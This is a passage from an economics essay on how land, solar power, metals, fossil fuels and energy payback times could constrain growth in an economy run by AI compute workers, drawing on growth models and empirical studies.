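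The estimate converts land quality and population into income using a production function like the one in the earlier growth model, with σ equal to one. Natural resources and capital each have a share of 25 percent. Income per person then changes in proportion to the cube root of quality-adjusted land per person, so doubling the population lowers income per person by about 21 percent. The exponent is one-third instead of one-quarter because lower output also reduces saving and capital.

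In Tanzania, population growth between 2010 and 2100 lowers income per person by 46 percent compared with a constant population. Worse land lowers it by 18 percent, even in the most severe climate scenario. The loss from population growth is equivalent to a drag on growth of almost 0.7 percentage points a year, more than twice Nordhaus's total for the world. In India, income differs by about 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest population forecasts, and by about 10 between climate scenarios.

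These losses depend on the 25 percent resource share, which the team took from earlier work. They consider it reasonable for poor countries and probably too high for rich ones. With a share of 5 percent, Tanzania's loss from population growth would be about 12 percent. The model also leaves out the benefit of the ideas that more people would produce. Eden and Kuruc include this benefit and find that it outweighs the scarcity of resources. In their estimates, a 1 percent larger population makes each person between 0.17 and 0.8 percent richer in the long run. If they had used a resource share of 25 percent, the low end of that range would be slightly negative.

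Henderson and colleagues calculate a world total only for climate change. In a scenario of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, warming lowers world output in 2100 by 3.7 percent. This slows growth by 0.04 percentage points a year, close to Nordhaus's figure. They compare this with an earlier study by Marshall Burke and colleagues, which put the loss at about 23 percent, or 0.29 points a year. If Burke's team is right, warming alone would slow growth nearly as much as everything in Nordhaus's table combined.

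### Has the loss of nature already slowed growth?

Productivity growth has been slowing in rich countries for decades. Worldwide, the part of growth that labor and machinery do not explain averaged −0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023. In *Eroding Natural Capital*, Caron argues that damage to nature is a major cause of this slowdown. Standard growth calculations leave out natural capital, which is the resources, ecosystems and stable climate that an economy relies on, so its decline would look like a failure of technology.

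The strongest evidence that land and resources slow growth comes from the United Nations Environment Programme, which estimates that natural capital per person fell by half between 1992 and 2019. Natural capital makes up 18 percent of all capital in the UN's accounts. If it matters for output in proportion to that share, the decline would have lowered growth in output per person by a little under half a percentage point a year.

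But about half of that decline came from population growth. World population grew faster in the 1960s, when productivity was rising quickly, so this half cannot explain a later slowdown. The other half, a 28 percent fall in total natural capital, would account for about 0.2 points a year. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the World Bank, which values fewer of nature's services, finds that total natural capital rose by 5 percent between 1995 and 2020.

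Caron also cites an analysis by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which natural capital held back growth in 30 of 52 countries. The analysis's measure of natural capital mainly covers resources people extract or harvest, so a country that closes its coal mines can record a negative contribution without having damaged anything. Caron acknowledges that researchers disagree about both the size and the direction of the effect.

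So the loss of nature probably explains only a small part of the slowdown. A more serious concern for a fast-growing economy is a point Caron takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta: machines can partly replace timber or fish, but nothing can replace most of the services that keep ecosystems working. Ecosystems can also absorb damage for a long time and then collapse suddenly, so a collapse could come without warning even if the past drag on growth was small.

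### The drag at 30 percent growth

Suppose that natural resources receive 5 percent of income and their supply is fixed. If machines and compute workers increase by 1 percent a year, output grows by 0.95 percent, so the drag on growth is 0.05 percentage points. If they increase by 30 percent a year, output grows by 28.5 percent and the drag is 1.5 points. That is five times Nordhaus's total, but it would be small relative to the economy's growth rate.

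This calculation leaves out the investment lost because output is lower. The economy with cheap compute workers would grow by 44 percent a year if production needed no land. A land share of 5 percent directly lowers that growth by 2.2 percentage points, but average growth over the first ten years falls by 6 points, to 38 percent.

Nordhaus's table implies a similar result for a fast-growing economy. The 19.4 percent loss in 2050 comes after the economy without resource limits has grown about sixfold. At 30 percent a year, that takes seven years instead of seventy. If growing sixfold caused the same loss, growth would be about 26 percent a year instead of 30. The loss could be larger, because seven years leaves little time to build new energy systems, or smaller, because workers built from compute could do far more research in that time than people would.

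The figure of 1.5 points also depends on σ being one, which keeps the resource share at 5 percent. The next table shows the direct drag for other values of σ, assuming machines and compute workers keep increasing by 30 percent a year with no resource-saving technology.

| σ | Drag at the start | After the stock grows tenfold (9 years) | After it grows a hundredfold (18 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 10 points | 25 points |
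| 0.8 | 1.5 points | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

If σ were 0.5, the drag in an economy whose stock grows by 3 percent a year would take almost 80 years to rise from 0.15 points to 1 point. Resource-saving technology that improved by 2 or 3 percent a year could largely prevent that rise, but it would make little difference in an economy growing ten times as fast.

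## Land for food, buildings and solar power

The growth models treat land as a single input, but people pay for it for three reasons: its soil grows food, its location puts them close to other people and to power lines and cables, and its surface collects sunlight. Humans need all three. A compute worker doesn't eat, so it doesn't need soil. Location still matters somewhat, because a data center needs power and a data connection, and a delivery robot has to be near its customers. If the economy runs mainly on solar power, a compute worker's largest use of land is the area that collects its electricity.

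### Soil

Economists have measured land's output elasticity most directly in farming. Johnson and Vollrath, in *The Role of Land in Temperate and Tropical Agriculture*, inferred it from where rural people live. Workers can move between neighboring districts, so wages there should be about equal. A district with better growing conditions attracts more farmers until crowding lowers what an extra farmer earns to the level in neighboring districts. If land's elasticity is high, crowding lowers earnings quickly, so few extra farmers come.

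With data on 28,475 districts in 151 countries, Johnson and Vollrath estimated an elasticity of 0.285 in temperate districts, which suit crops such as wheat, and 0.126 in tropical ones, which suit crops such as cassava. In their model, land that is 1 percent more productive supports 3.5 percent more farmers per hectare in a temperate district and 8 percent more in a tropical one. The difference between climates remains under other definitions of the tropics and with other population data, but the levels are less certain. When they counted farm workers instead of rural residents, for a smaller set of countries, the estimates fell to 0.19 for temperate districts and 0.02 for tropical ones. The estimates also cover only staple crops.

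In *The Effect of Agricultural Technology on the Speed of Development*, Eberhardt and Vollrath (2015) used yearly data from 128 countries and found an average land elasticity of 0.20. They broke down the elasticity of labor, not land, by climate, and found about 0.15 in temperate countries and 0.35 to 0.55 in tropical and highland ones. This fits the other study reasonably well, because a higher labor elasticity leaves a smaller share for land and the remaining inputs.

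These elasticities are well above the 5 percent share assumed for the whole economy. With σ at one, doubling the workers and machines on temperate farmland raises the harvest by 64 percent, compared with 93 percent for output as a whole. But farming produces only about 4 percent of world output, so even an elasticity of 0.3 would give farmland little more than 1 percent of world income. Demand for food also depends on the number of people, and each person can eat only so much. Richer people eat more meat, which takes far more land than grain, but even a thousandfold increase in compute workers would not add any people to feed.

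### Location

Urban areas covered 3.6 million square kilometers in 2011 and agriculture covered 48 million, according to World Bank figures cited in *The Skyscraper Revolution* (Ahlfeldt, Baum-Snow and Jedwab, 2026). Builders can partly replace expensive city land with capital by adding floors.

Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimated how tall buildings affect a city's population and land use. Tall buildings cost less where bedrock lies at a convenient depth, so they compared large and small cities on good and bad bedrock, across 11,257 cities in developing economies, between 1975 and 2015. Doubling the combined height of a city's tall buildings raised its population by about 9 percent and reduced its built-up area by about 11 percent.

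But many governments limit building heights. In the team's model, removing these limits in developing economies would make the average worker 3.7 percent better off and lower the total value of land by 3.9 percent. So part of what landowners earn comes from building rules, which governments can change, rather than from a physical shortage of land. This helps explain why landowners often support the rules.

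Most cities still grow outward. *As Cities Grow, They Spread Out Rather Than Rise* (Zhang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tracked 589 growing cities from 1975 to 2025. In more than 90 percent of them, the average height of residential buildings fell as the population rose, because most new homes were built on the outskirts and were lower than the existing ones. The two findings are compatible, since a city can add towers downtown while its average height falls. But they suggest estimates of what taller buildings could do poorly predict what cities will build, at least while land on the edge is cheap.

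Robot builders would make each extra floor cheaper, which would increase the economic loss from height limits. Automation might weaken demand for central locations. About half of the gain in Ahlfeldt and colleagues' model comes from higher real wages, partly because people are more productive when they work near one another. Compute workers can exchange information over a cable, so if they did most of the work, people would have less reason to live near jobs, though they would still want to live near friends and good schools.

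### Sunlight

Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to measure the area of 736 American solar farms and compared it with their output. For farms that opened in 2019, the median output was 447 megawatt-hours per acre a year with fixed panels and 394 with panels that turn to follow the sun, or 11 to 13 watts per square meter averaged over day and night. These figures count only the area the panel arrays occupy, which at one Nevada plant was 69 percent of the site. If that share is typical, a solar farm delivers about 8 watts per square meter of its whole site.

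At the central estimates, a compute worker that only thinks uses 90 watts and needs about 11 square meters of solar farm, about the size of a parking space. One that also does physical work with a robot body uses an estimated 340 watts and needs about 43 square meters.

| Number of compute workers | Solar area, thinking only | Solar area, with robot bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11,000 km² (about Jamaica) | 43,000 km² (about Denmark) |
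| 100 billion | 1.1 million km² (about an eighth of the Sahara) | 4.3 million km² (about half the Sahara) |
| 1 trillion | 11 million km² (more than the Sahara) | 43 million km² (29 percent of all land) |

A billion compute workers, six times the American workforce, would therefore need very little land. A trillion with robot bodies would need nearly as much land as farming uses now, and more than the world's about 28 million square kilometers of desert and other barren land outside the ice sheets. At 30 percent growth a year, the number of workers would go from a billion to a trillion in 26 years.

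The area needed depends heavily on how much computation each worker requires. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the highest estimate considered earlier, a billion workers with robot bodies would need 1.2 million square kilometers, and a trillion would need more than twice the Earth's entire surface. At the lowest estimate, a trillion workers without bodies would fit in an area the size of Iceland.

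Epoch AI's *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy* supports the central figure using a different method. It compares the amount of text OpenAI's models can process in a day with the amount a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. It estimates that OpenAI's hardware, equivalent to about 480,000 H100 chips, could run 7 million digital workers on tasks AI can already do. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, each worker uses about 100 watts. But the 90 percent range runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, or from 1,800 watts per worker down to about 2, so the agreement is only weak support for the central figure.

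These areas also leave out factories. If each compute worker operated machinery that used another kilowatt on average, a worker with a robot body would need about 170 square meters instead of 43, and a trillion of them would need more land than Earth has.

Better solar farms would reduce the land needed. Bolinger found that median output per acre rose by 25 to 33 percent between 2011 and 2019, or about 3 percent a year. Output could rise further because panels cover only a quarter to a half of the ground within the arrays, and very sunny deserts would yield more than the typical American site. But even if output per square meter tripled, an economy whose electricity use grew by 30 percent a year would use up the gain in about four years.

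### Permission to build

The world is nowhere near running out of space for solar farms. What developers lack is suitable sites where they have permission to build.

Developers often build solar farms on farmland because it tends to be flat, open and close to power lines, even though the panels don't need soil. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (2025) reports that 86 percent of large solar farms in the part of the United States it covers are mainly on agricultural land. Local rules can prevent developers from using a good site. The study's map of these rules shows that some jurisdictions allow solar farms, some prohibit them, and others have zoning rules that don't mention them.

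Solar panels can be built on land other than prime farmland, at a cost that varies from place to place. *Beyond Prime Farmland* (2025) maps alternatives, including contaminated land and rooftops, across roughly 2,400 counties in the eastern United States and calculates the cost of solar electricity for each. Rooftops need no new land, but they could supply only a small part of the power a trillion compute workers would use. Deserts have far more space, but many are far from the people and factories that need the power. Using them requires long transmission lines, which are slow to build and need their own permits.

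A data center that draws a gigawatt might occupy a few square kilometers, while a solar farm to supply it would cover about 125. Local pauses on new grid connections, which the IEA described in 2026, can still stop a data center project where there is plenty of empty land.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects such limits to be mostly political and doubts that they could stop an automated economy. If one American state banned the robots, construction would move to another, which would collect the profits. This is persuasive for data centers and factories, which can operate in many places. It is weaker for power lines, because a line from a desert to a city has to cross all the land in between, and one county's refusal can delay the whole project. The argument also assumes that some place with enough land, equipment and political stability will allow the construction.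 That seems likely, but finding such a place and building there could still take years, a long delay for an economy that would otherwise double every two or three years.

### Could compute outbid farms and homes?

Solar developers can already outbid growers of most crops for land. An acre of solar farm, counting the whole site, produces about 280 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that is worth about $11,000, while an acre of American corn brings in less than $1,000. Most of the solar revenue has to pay for equipment, but a developer who spent a tenth of it on rent could offer more than the corn crop is worth.

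The owners of compute workers could pay far more than that. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* values the work of a robot that runs around the clock at $260,000 a year, assuming it earns $30 an hour. An acre of solar farm can power about 24 such robots, including their computation, so it would support $6 million of work a year. Robots would earn much less once they were plentiful. Even then, an annual rent of $10,000 an acre would add only about $420 a year to the cost of each robot, compared with the $30,000 the paper assumes for its body. High land prices would therefore do little to discourage these owners from expanding.

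Although solar developers can afford high rents, they won't pay more for farmland than they save by not building in the desert, as long as empty desert is available. If desert electricity costs an extra $10 per megawatt-hour to deliver, a site near customers is worth up to $2,800 more per acre each year. That is many times what most farmers pay in rent, so tenant farmers near power lines could lose their fields, while farmers who own their land would do very well.

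The effect on the food supply would be small at first. Even if every solar farm stood on farmland, powering a billion compute workers with robot bodies would take about 0.1 percent of it, and powering 100 billion would take 9 percent. Solar farms on deserts and other barren land could in principle power about 650 billion. Beyond that number, farms and solar power would compete for land on a large scale. This would happen sooner if politics or missing power lines kept the deserts out of use. Food prices would then depend on how much more farmers could grow on each remaining acre.

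Governments could reserve farmland for food through zoning, at little cost to the economy while other land was plentiful. Protecting housing is harder. Data centers may compete with homes for sites on the edge of some cities, but solar developers have no reason to buy expensive urban land. More of the pressure on housing would probably come from people who had grown rich from owning compute workers and wanted to live in the same neighborhoods as everyone else. Allowing taller buildings would relieve that pressure, but putting solar farms in the desert would not.

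## Metals and fossil fuels

Robots, power lines and solar farms contain a lot of metal, and most industry still runs on fossil fuels. Metal stays in use for decades, so an economy mines it mainly to add equipment. Fuel can be burned only once, so an economy needs new fuel every year even if it adds no equipment.

In *Dynamic Analysis of Global Copper Flows*, Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza (2013) estimated that about 350 million of the roughly 550 million tonnes of copper mined between 1910 and 2010, or almost two-thirds, were still in use in 2010. Most of the rest had gone to landfills, corroded away or remained in old equipment that nobody removed.

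### Reserves and resources

The US Geological Survey (2026) defines a resource as a deposit that miners could extract profitably now or might be able to later. Resources include deposits that geologists expect to exist but have not found. Reserves are the part that miners could extract profitably now.

World copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, or 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate. Reserves can grow even as copper is mined, so this doesn't mean copper will run out in 43 years. Reserves were 280 million tonnes in 1970 and are now three and a half times as large, although miners have produced 712 million tonnes since then. Drilling is expensive, so mining companies explore only as much ore as their plans require. The International Copper Association (2018), an industry group, calculates that reserves stayed between 26 and 61 years of output from 1950 to 2017.

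Better technology also turns rock that was not worth mining into reserves. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2019) models mining firms that replace the reserves they use up by investing in new extraction methods. In the model, prices can stay stable while extraction grows exponentially, which matches the historical pattern.

Resources are a better guide than reserves to what is left, though a rough one. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Together they would last more than 200 years at the present rate of mining, but less than 16 years if mining grew by 30 percent a year. The estimate may well rise, since the 1970 figure was only 1.6 billion tonnes, but at that growth rate doubling the estimate would add less than three years.

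### Poorer ore

Miners have to turn to poorer deposits long before the last one is empty. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the average grade of copper ore (the share that is copper) at about 2 percent in 1900 and 0.5 percent today. A mine has to dig up and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper at a grade of 0.5 percent, and 400 tonnes at 0.25 percent. Binder therefore assumes that halving the grade doubles the equipment a mine needs per tonne of metal.

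Total costs rise less than this, because smelting costs don't depend on the ore's grade. Mills first turn the ore into a concentrate that is about 30 percent copper, whatever its original grade. Binder cites a comparison of 34 metals, which implies that halving the grade raises total energy use by about 50 percent.

Technology can offset some of the increase. Arndt and Philibert (2025) argue that better methods have let miners work poorer copper deposits without using much more energy. In Chile, however, ore grades fell by 25 percent between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent, according to another study Binder cites, though some of the rise in energy use may reflect higher output.

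A much steeper rise may come later. In *Earth resources* (1979), the geologist Brian Skinner explains that nine elements, including iron and aluminum, make up 99 percent of the continental crust, mostly in silicate minerals such as feldspar and mica. Copper is so scarce that in ordinary rock its atoms replace similar atoms inside other minerals. It generally forms its own minerals only where unusual geological processes have concentrated it to about 0.1 percent or more.

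Mines depend on separate copper minerals because a mill can crush the rock and pick out the grains. To get copper out of a silicate, a plant would have to break down the mineral. Skinner called the change from separate copper minerals to silicates the mineralogical barrier. He estimated the energy needed to extract copper on each side of it, using data from copper mines for ordinary ore and the energy used to extract aluminum from clay for silicates.

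| Source of copper | Copper content | Fuel energy per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ore in the 1970s | 0.7 percent | 34,000 kWh |
| Poorest usable ore | 0.1 percent | 160,000 kWh |
| Silicate rock | 0.1 percent | 1.6 million kWh |
| Silicate rock | 0.01 percent | 16 million kWh |

The last row extends Skinner's method to poorer rock, because large bodies of silicate rock with as much as 0.1 percent copper probably don't exist. Crossing the barrier would therefore increase the energy needed about a hundredfold. If all the energy came as electricity, producing a tonne of copper would take about 5 million kilowatt-hours. At $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $200,000, nearly 20 times the record American copper price of 2025.

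These figures are rough, since nobody mines copper this way. Geologists are also unsure how much metal lies on each side of the barrier. *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977) treats it as possible, but not established, that silicates hold most of the metal in the crust. Skinner expected worldwide shortages of scarce metals within a century. Copper reserves have grown in the nearly 50 years since.

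### Copper for an economy ten times as large

Binder assumes that an economy needs copper in proportion to its size, and that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the economy then requires doubling cumulative mining, from 800 million tonnes to 1,600 million. Miners use the best ore first, so the grade of the last ore they need falls to 0.37 percent, and equipment per tonne of copper rises to 1.4 times today's level. For an economy five times as large as today's, the grade falls to 0.25 percent and equipment per tonne doubles. For one ten times as large, the grade falls to about 0.15 percent and equipment per tonne rises to 3.3 times today's level. That grade is close to the barrier, where Binder warns that the smooth trend probably breaks down.

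Binder's "nearly all" is too high, because Glöser and colleagues found about two-thirds. If that share still holds, some 530 million tonnes are in use today, and an economy ten times as large would need another 4.8 billion, just within the estimated resources of 5 billion tonnes. On Binder's assumption it would need another 7.2 billion, and the resources would run out when the economy was about seven times its present size.

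An economy that grows slowly also has to replace the copper it loses as it grows. These losses are small in a fast boom, because copper products last about 25 years on average, while an economy growing 30 percent a year becomes ten times larger in nine years.

People would compete with compute workers for this metal. UNEP (2010) estimated that raising everyone to rich countries' level of metal use would require three to nine times the stocks then in use. Higher living standards alone could take up most of the range that Binder considers.

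### Abundant metals and rare ones

Copper limits growth more than any other metal that industry uses in bulk. The table shows Binder's estimates of how much mining equipment each tonne of metal would require, relative to today, if technology did not improve and industry did not substitute one metal for another.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
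| Iron, aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron and aluminum are so common that they have no mineralogical barrier. Iron ore contains between 30 and 65 percent iron, so the poorest ore is still about half as rich as the best. Aluminum makes up 8 percent of the crust, and the main limit on its production is the electricity for smelting.

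Dysprosium helps the strong magnets in electric motors work at high temperatures, so an economy with many robots might need a lot of it. It occurs mixed with other rare earth elements, and miners can't choose the proportions. They would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, and if nobody bought the rest, dysprosium buyers would have to cover the full cost. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

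Mines produce 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year. One type of electrolyzer, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt of capacity, so the world's entire output would equip at most about 20 gigawatts a year. Another type needs no iridium, so the shortage would limit one technology without stopping hydrogen production.

### Replacing and reusing metal

Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It conducts 61 percent as well as copper of the same thickness and is a third as dense, so an aluminum cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs about half as much. Most overhead transmission lines already use it. Motors and transformers with aluminum windings are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which is acceptable in most factories but could be awkward in a robot's hand. Flanagan also lists optical fiber, plastic pipes and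 steel or titanium heat exchangers as substitutes for copper.

Substituting aluminum for copper limits how expensive copper scarcity can become. Half a tonne of aluminum can replace a tonne of copper in a cable, and smelting that half tonne takes about 7,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Extracting the tonne of copper from common rock would take several hundred times as much. An economy would therefore use aluminum wherever it could and save its copper for the remaining uses.

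Recycling helps much less during a boom. Glöser and colleagues estimate that recyclers recover about 45 percent of the copper in discarded products, but the larger problem is that those products were made when the economy used less copper. If products last 25 years and copper use grows by 3 percent a year, the products discarded each year contain about half as much copper as the economy uses that year. If use grows by 30 percent a year, they contain only about 0.14 percent as much, so even perfect recycling would barely reduce the need for mining. Robots and servers that wore out after five years would supply more scrap, up to about a quarter of current use.

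Once growth stops, recycling becomes essential. At a recovery rate of 45 percent, an economy loses four-fifths of its copper in two product lifetimes and has to mine replacements indefinitely.

The seabed could supply some of the other metals. Vehicles could vacuum up nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock that lie 4 to 6 kilometers down in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. The nodules there hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and more than four times as much cobalt as the reserves on land. Their 230 million tonnes of copper equal only ten years of mining at today's rate. By 2025 nobody had mined the nodules commercially, and the international authority that regulates seabed mining had not finished its rules for it.

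### How much metal depletion slows growth

The automated economy in Binder's model grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling in about ten and a half months, if it reinvests all its output and runs its factories around the clock. Binder then assumed that mines need more equipment, two to three times as much for copper, nickel, lead and zinc and about 1.5 times as much for iron and other ores. The growth rate fell by about 0.02, which lengthens the doubling time by eight days. Binder's detailed results imply a fall closer to 0.01, so 0.02 is a cautious estimate.

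The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment, and a growing economy needs far more steel than copper. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only to 0.75.

The model overstates the loss by not letting manufacturers switch metals. But as ore gets poorer, the model increases only the equipment that mines use, not the energy. By Skinner's figures, producing a tonne of copper from 0.15 percent ore takes about 2.6 times as much energy as from 0.5 percent ore. Including the extra energy would add to the loss but probably would not change its order of magnitude.

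A more serious limitation is that the estimates stop at a tenfold economy, which growth of 0.79 a year would reach in three years. Beyond that point, the result depends almost entirely on substitution. Producing another 530 million tonnes of copper from common rock would take more than 90 times the electricity the world used in 2025. Growth would stop if the economy could not do without more copper, but it might barely slow if aluminum could be used instead.

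Delays in opening mines may matter sooner. If all buildings and other structures took two years to come into use, growth in Binder's model would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, a far larger drop than poorer ore causes. New mines often take longer than two years to open, partly because of permits.

Processing is a bottleneck too. China mined 8 percent of the world's copper in 2025 but refined almost half of it. USGS (2026) reports that China restricts exports of 14 minerals, and the US government added copper, silicon and silver to its list of critical minerals in November 2025. In *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) expect data centers to strain mineral supply mainly through their power equipment and their demand for processing capacity, rather than through their chips. Investment can relieve these shortages, unlike a lack of good ore.

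### Oil, gas and coal

Oil is much scarcer relative to what growth would require. By 2024 the world had extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the factories, roads and equipment that exist today. People burned most of the rest in vehicles and heating systems.

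Doubling the capital stock with today's methods would therefore take another 500 billion barrels of oil, or 700 to 1,000 billion counting the oil the economy burns in the meantime. Expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than remains. Oil shale might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would barely be enough.

The figure of 500 billion barrels is an informed guess. Binder based it on investment's share of world output, about 25 percent, and on an estimate that the industries supplying that investment use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the average. If the true figure were half as large, a fivefold economy would need about 1,000 billion barrels for construction, leaving 500 billion to run everything during the expansion. That would still be tight, so the conclusion that oil cannot power a long boom is fairly robust.

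Natural gas would last longer, because the world has used only 16 percent of the recoverable total. An economy five times as large would need about 300 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic meters, and one ten times as large would need about 675 trillion. Coal is plentiful enough for any economy Binder considers, though burning that much would badly damage the climate. Coal would also cost more as surface mines ran out. Coal from the large surface mines of the Powder River Basin in the American West costs $11 a short ton, compared with more than $60 from underground mines in Appalachia.

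Depletion of oil and gas slows growth far more than depletion of metals. In Binder's model, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year if oil and gas producers needed five times as much equipment, and to 0.41 if they needed ten times as much. But this assumes the economy keeps using oil and gas as it does now. Fuels are relatively easy to replace with one another, and electric motors can do most of what engines do, so a growing economy would probably switch to solar or nuclear power before oil became that expensive.

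### A century of falling prices

If metals and fuels had been getting scarcer, they should have become more expensive relative to labor. Nordhaus divided American resource prices by the hourly manufacturing wage to measure how much work it takes to buy a barrel of oil or a pound of copper. Between 1880 and 1970, the prices of oil and coal relative to wages fell by a factor of five to six and a half. Those of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over about a century. The main exception was standing timber, whose relative price rose by 1.5 percent a year from 1910 to 1986.

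The decline largely stopped around 1970. From then until 1989, when Nordhaus's series ends, most resources stayed at about the same price relative to wages, while zinc and timber became considerably more expensive. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour in the United States rose by 6 percent a year in copper mining but fell by 3.5 percent a year in oil and gas.

Inflation-adjusted prices were flat or falling up to 2018, so resources kept getting cheaper relative to labor wherever wages outpaced inflation. Prices since then show no clear sign of growing scarcity. Flanagan reports a record American copper price of $4.80 a pound for 2025, which analysts blamed mainly on uncertainty about tariffs. That was 13 percent higher than in 2021, but American wages rose by more over the same period.

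This history is a poor guide to an economy of compute workers, because it shows resource prices relative to human labor, which became more productive but could not multiply quickly. Once an economy can build workers, labor becomes plentiful and metal becomes more expensive relative to labor, even if mining technology keeps improving. Suppose machines and compute workers increase tenfold, which would take nine years at 30 percent growth a year, while the copper supply increases fivefold. If σ is one, the price of copper doubles relative to a compute worker's labor, which would reverse 30 to 45 years of the past decline.

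## How fast energy supply could grow

Robots and data centers need power, and building power plants takes energy. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If an economy runs entirely on one kind of power system, its payback time sets a maximum growth rate.

### Payback time as a speed limit

Suppose that solar panels supply all of an economy's energy and that their payback time is one year. Panels that produce 100 units of energy a year then take 100 units to build. If the economy spent all its energy on making panels, each unit it spent would add one unit a year to the supply. With a payback time of two years, each unit would add only half a unit a year. In general, the growth rate g cannot exceed

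g ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time in years. When T is one year, g is at most 1 a year. This rate compounds continuously, because new panels help to build more panels as soon as they start working. The energy supply therefore grows 2.7-fold in a year and doubles in about eight months.

*Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) derives the same limit for nuclear power. If a reactor takes five years to produce as much energy as building it used, and the number of reactors grows by 20 percent a year, building new reactors uses all the energy that the existing ones produce.

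An economy also needs energy for purposes other than expanding the supply. Expansion uses a share of energy equal to g × T, and growth of 30 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of g = 0.26.

| Payback time | Maximum growth per year | Shortest doubling time | Share of energy needed to grow by 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | no practical limit | 7 days | 0.7 percent |
| 1 year | 172 percent | 8 months | 26 percent |
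| 1.57 years | 89 percent | 13 months | 41 percent |
| 4 years | 28 percent | 2.8 years | more than the whole supply |

Explosive growth therefore requires a payback time below 3.8 years, unless the economy learns to produce more from each unit of energy.

Growth also makes the energy return of a source look much lower than it is over the source's lifetime. A solar panel that takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, and lasts for 30 years, returns 30 times that energy. But a fleet of such panels growing by 30 percent a year produces less than four times the energy that its expansion uses, because most of the panels are young. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) found that the lifetime return and the return of a growing fleet can differ substantially.

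Published energy payback times for solar power depend on how researchers count the energy that panels produce. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, cites 0.9 to 1.1 years from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. Such estimates usually credit panels with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity. An economy that runs on solar power has no such fuel to save. Beck counts only the electricity, and the resulting figures for rooftops and solar farms in Central Europe imply a payback time of 1.5 to 2 years.

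### What today's technology allows

Binder's model of American industry gives a similar figure. It estimates how long an industry's equipment would take to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers need. If robots do all the work, factories run around the clock, and nobody builds offices for human staff, steel mills take 19 days and factories that make machine tools take 29. Power generation takes 30 days with today's mix of sources, but 1.57 years if all the electricity comes from solar farms.

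The economy that still burns fossil fuels can grow at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. In the solar economy, power generation alone limits the rate to 0.64. Other industries have to expand at the same time, which lowers the maximum for the whole economy to 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months. If energy were free, the maximum would be about 1.5 a year. Energy is therefore the tightest constraint in this model, but the economy still could not double in weeks without that constraint, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

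*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares other energy sources using a version of the model that keeps the offices. In that version, the economy doubles in 11 months with today's energy mix. The table shows the doubling time if a single technology supplies all the electricity and electricity replaces fossil fuels everywhere else.

| Source of all electricity | Doubling time at 2023 costs | Doubling time at costs projected for 2035 |
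|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 14 months | 11 months |
| Wind | 15 months | 12 months |
| Nuclear | 17 months | 16 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 months | 17 months |

Switching to solar without storage lowers growth by about a quarter here but by more than half in the other calculation, so it is quite uncertain how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Even the slowest case in the table allows growth of 45 percent a year if the economy reinvests everything. If people consumed half the output, growth would fall to about 20 percent, which is fast by any historical standard but below the threshold for explosive growth.

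### A solar system designed to multiply

Ordinary solar panels contain a lot of glass and aluminum because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few weeks would gain little from that durability, since a panel built today would be a tiny part of the total within a year. Binder, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, therefore designed a solar power system that lasts only one year and uses as little material as possible.

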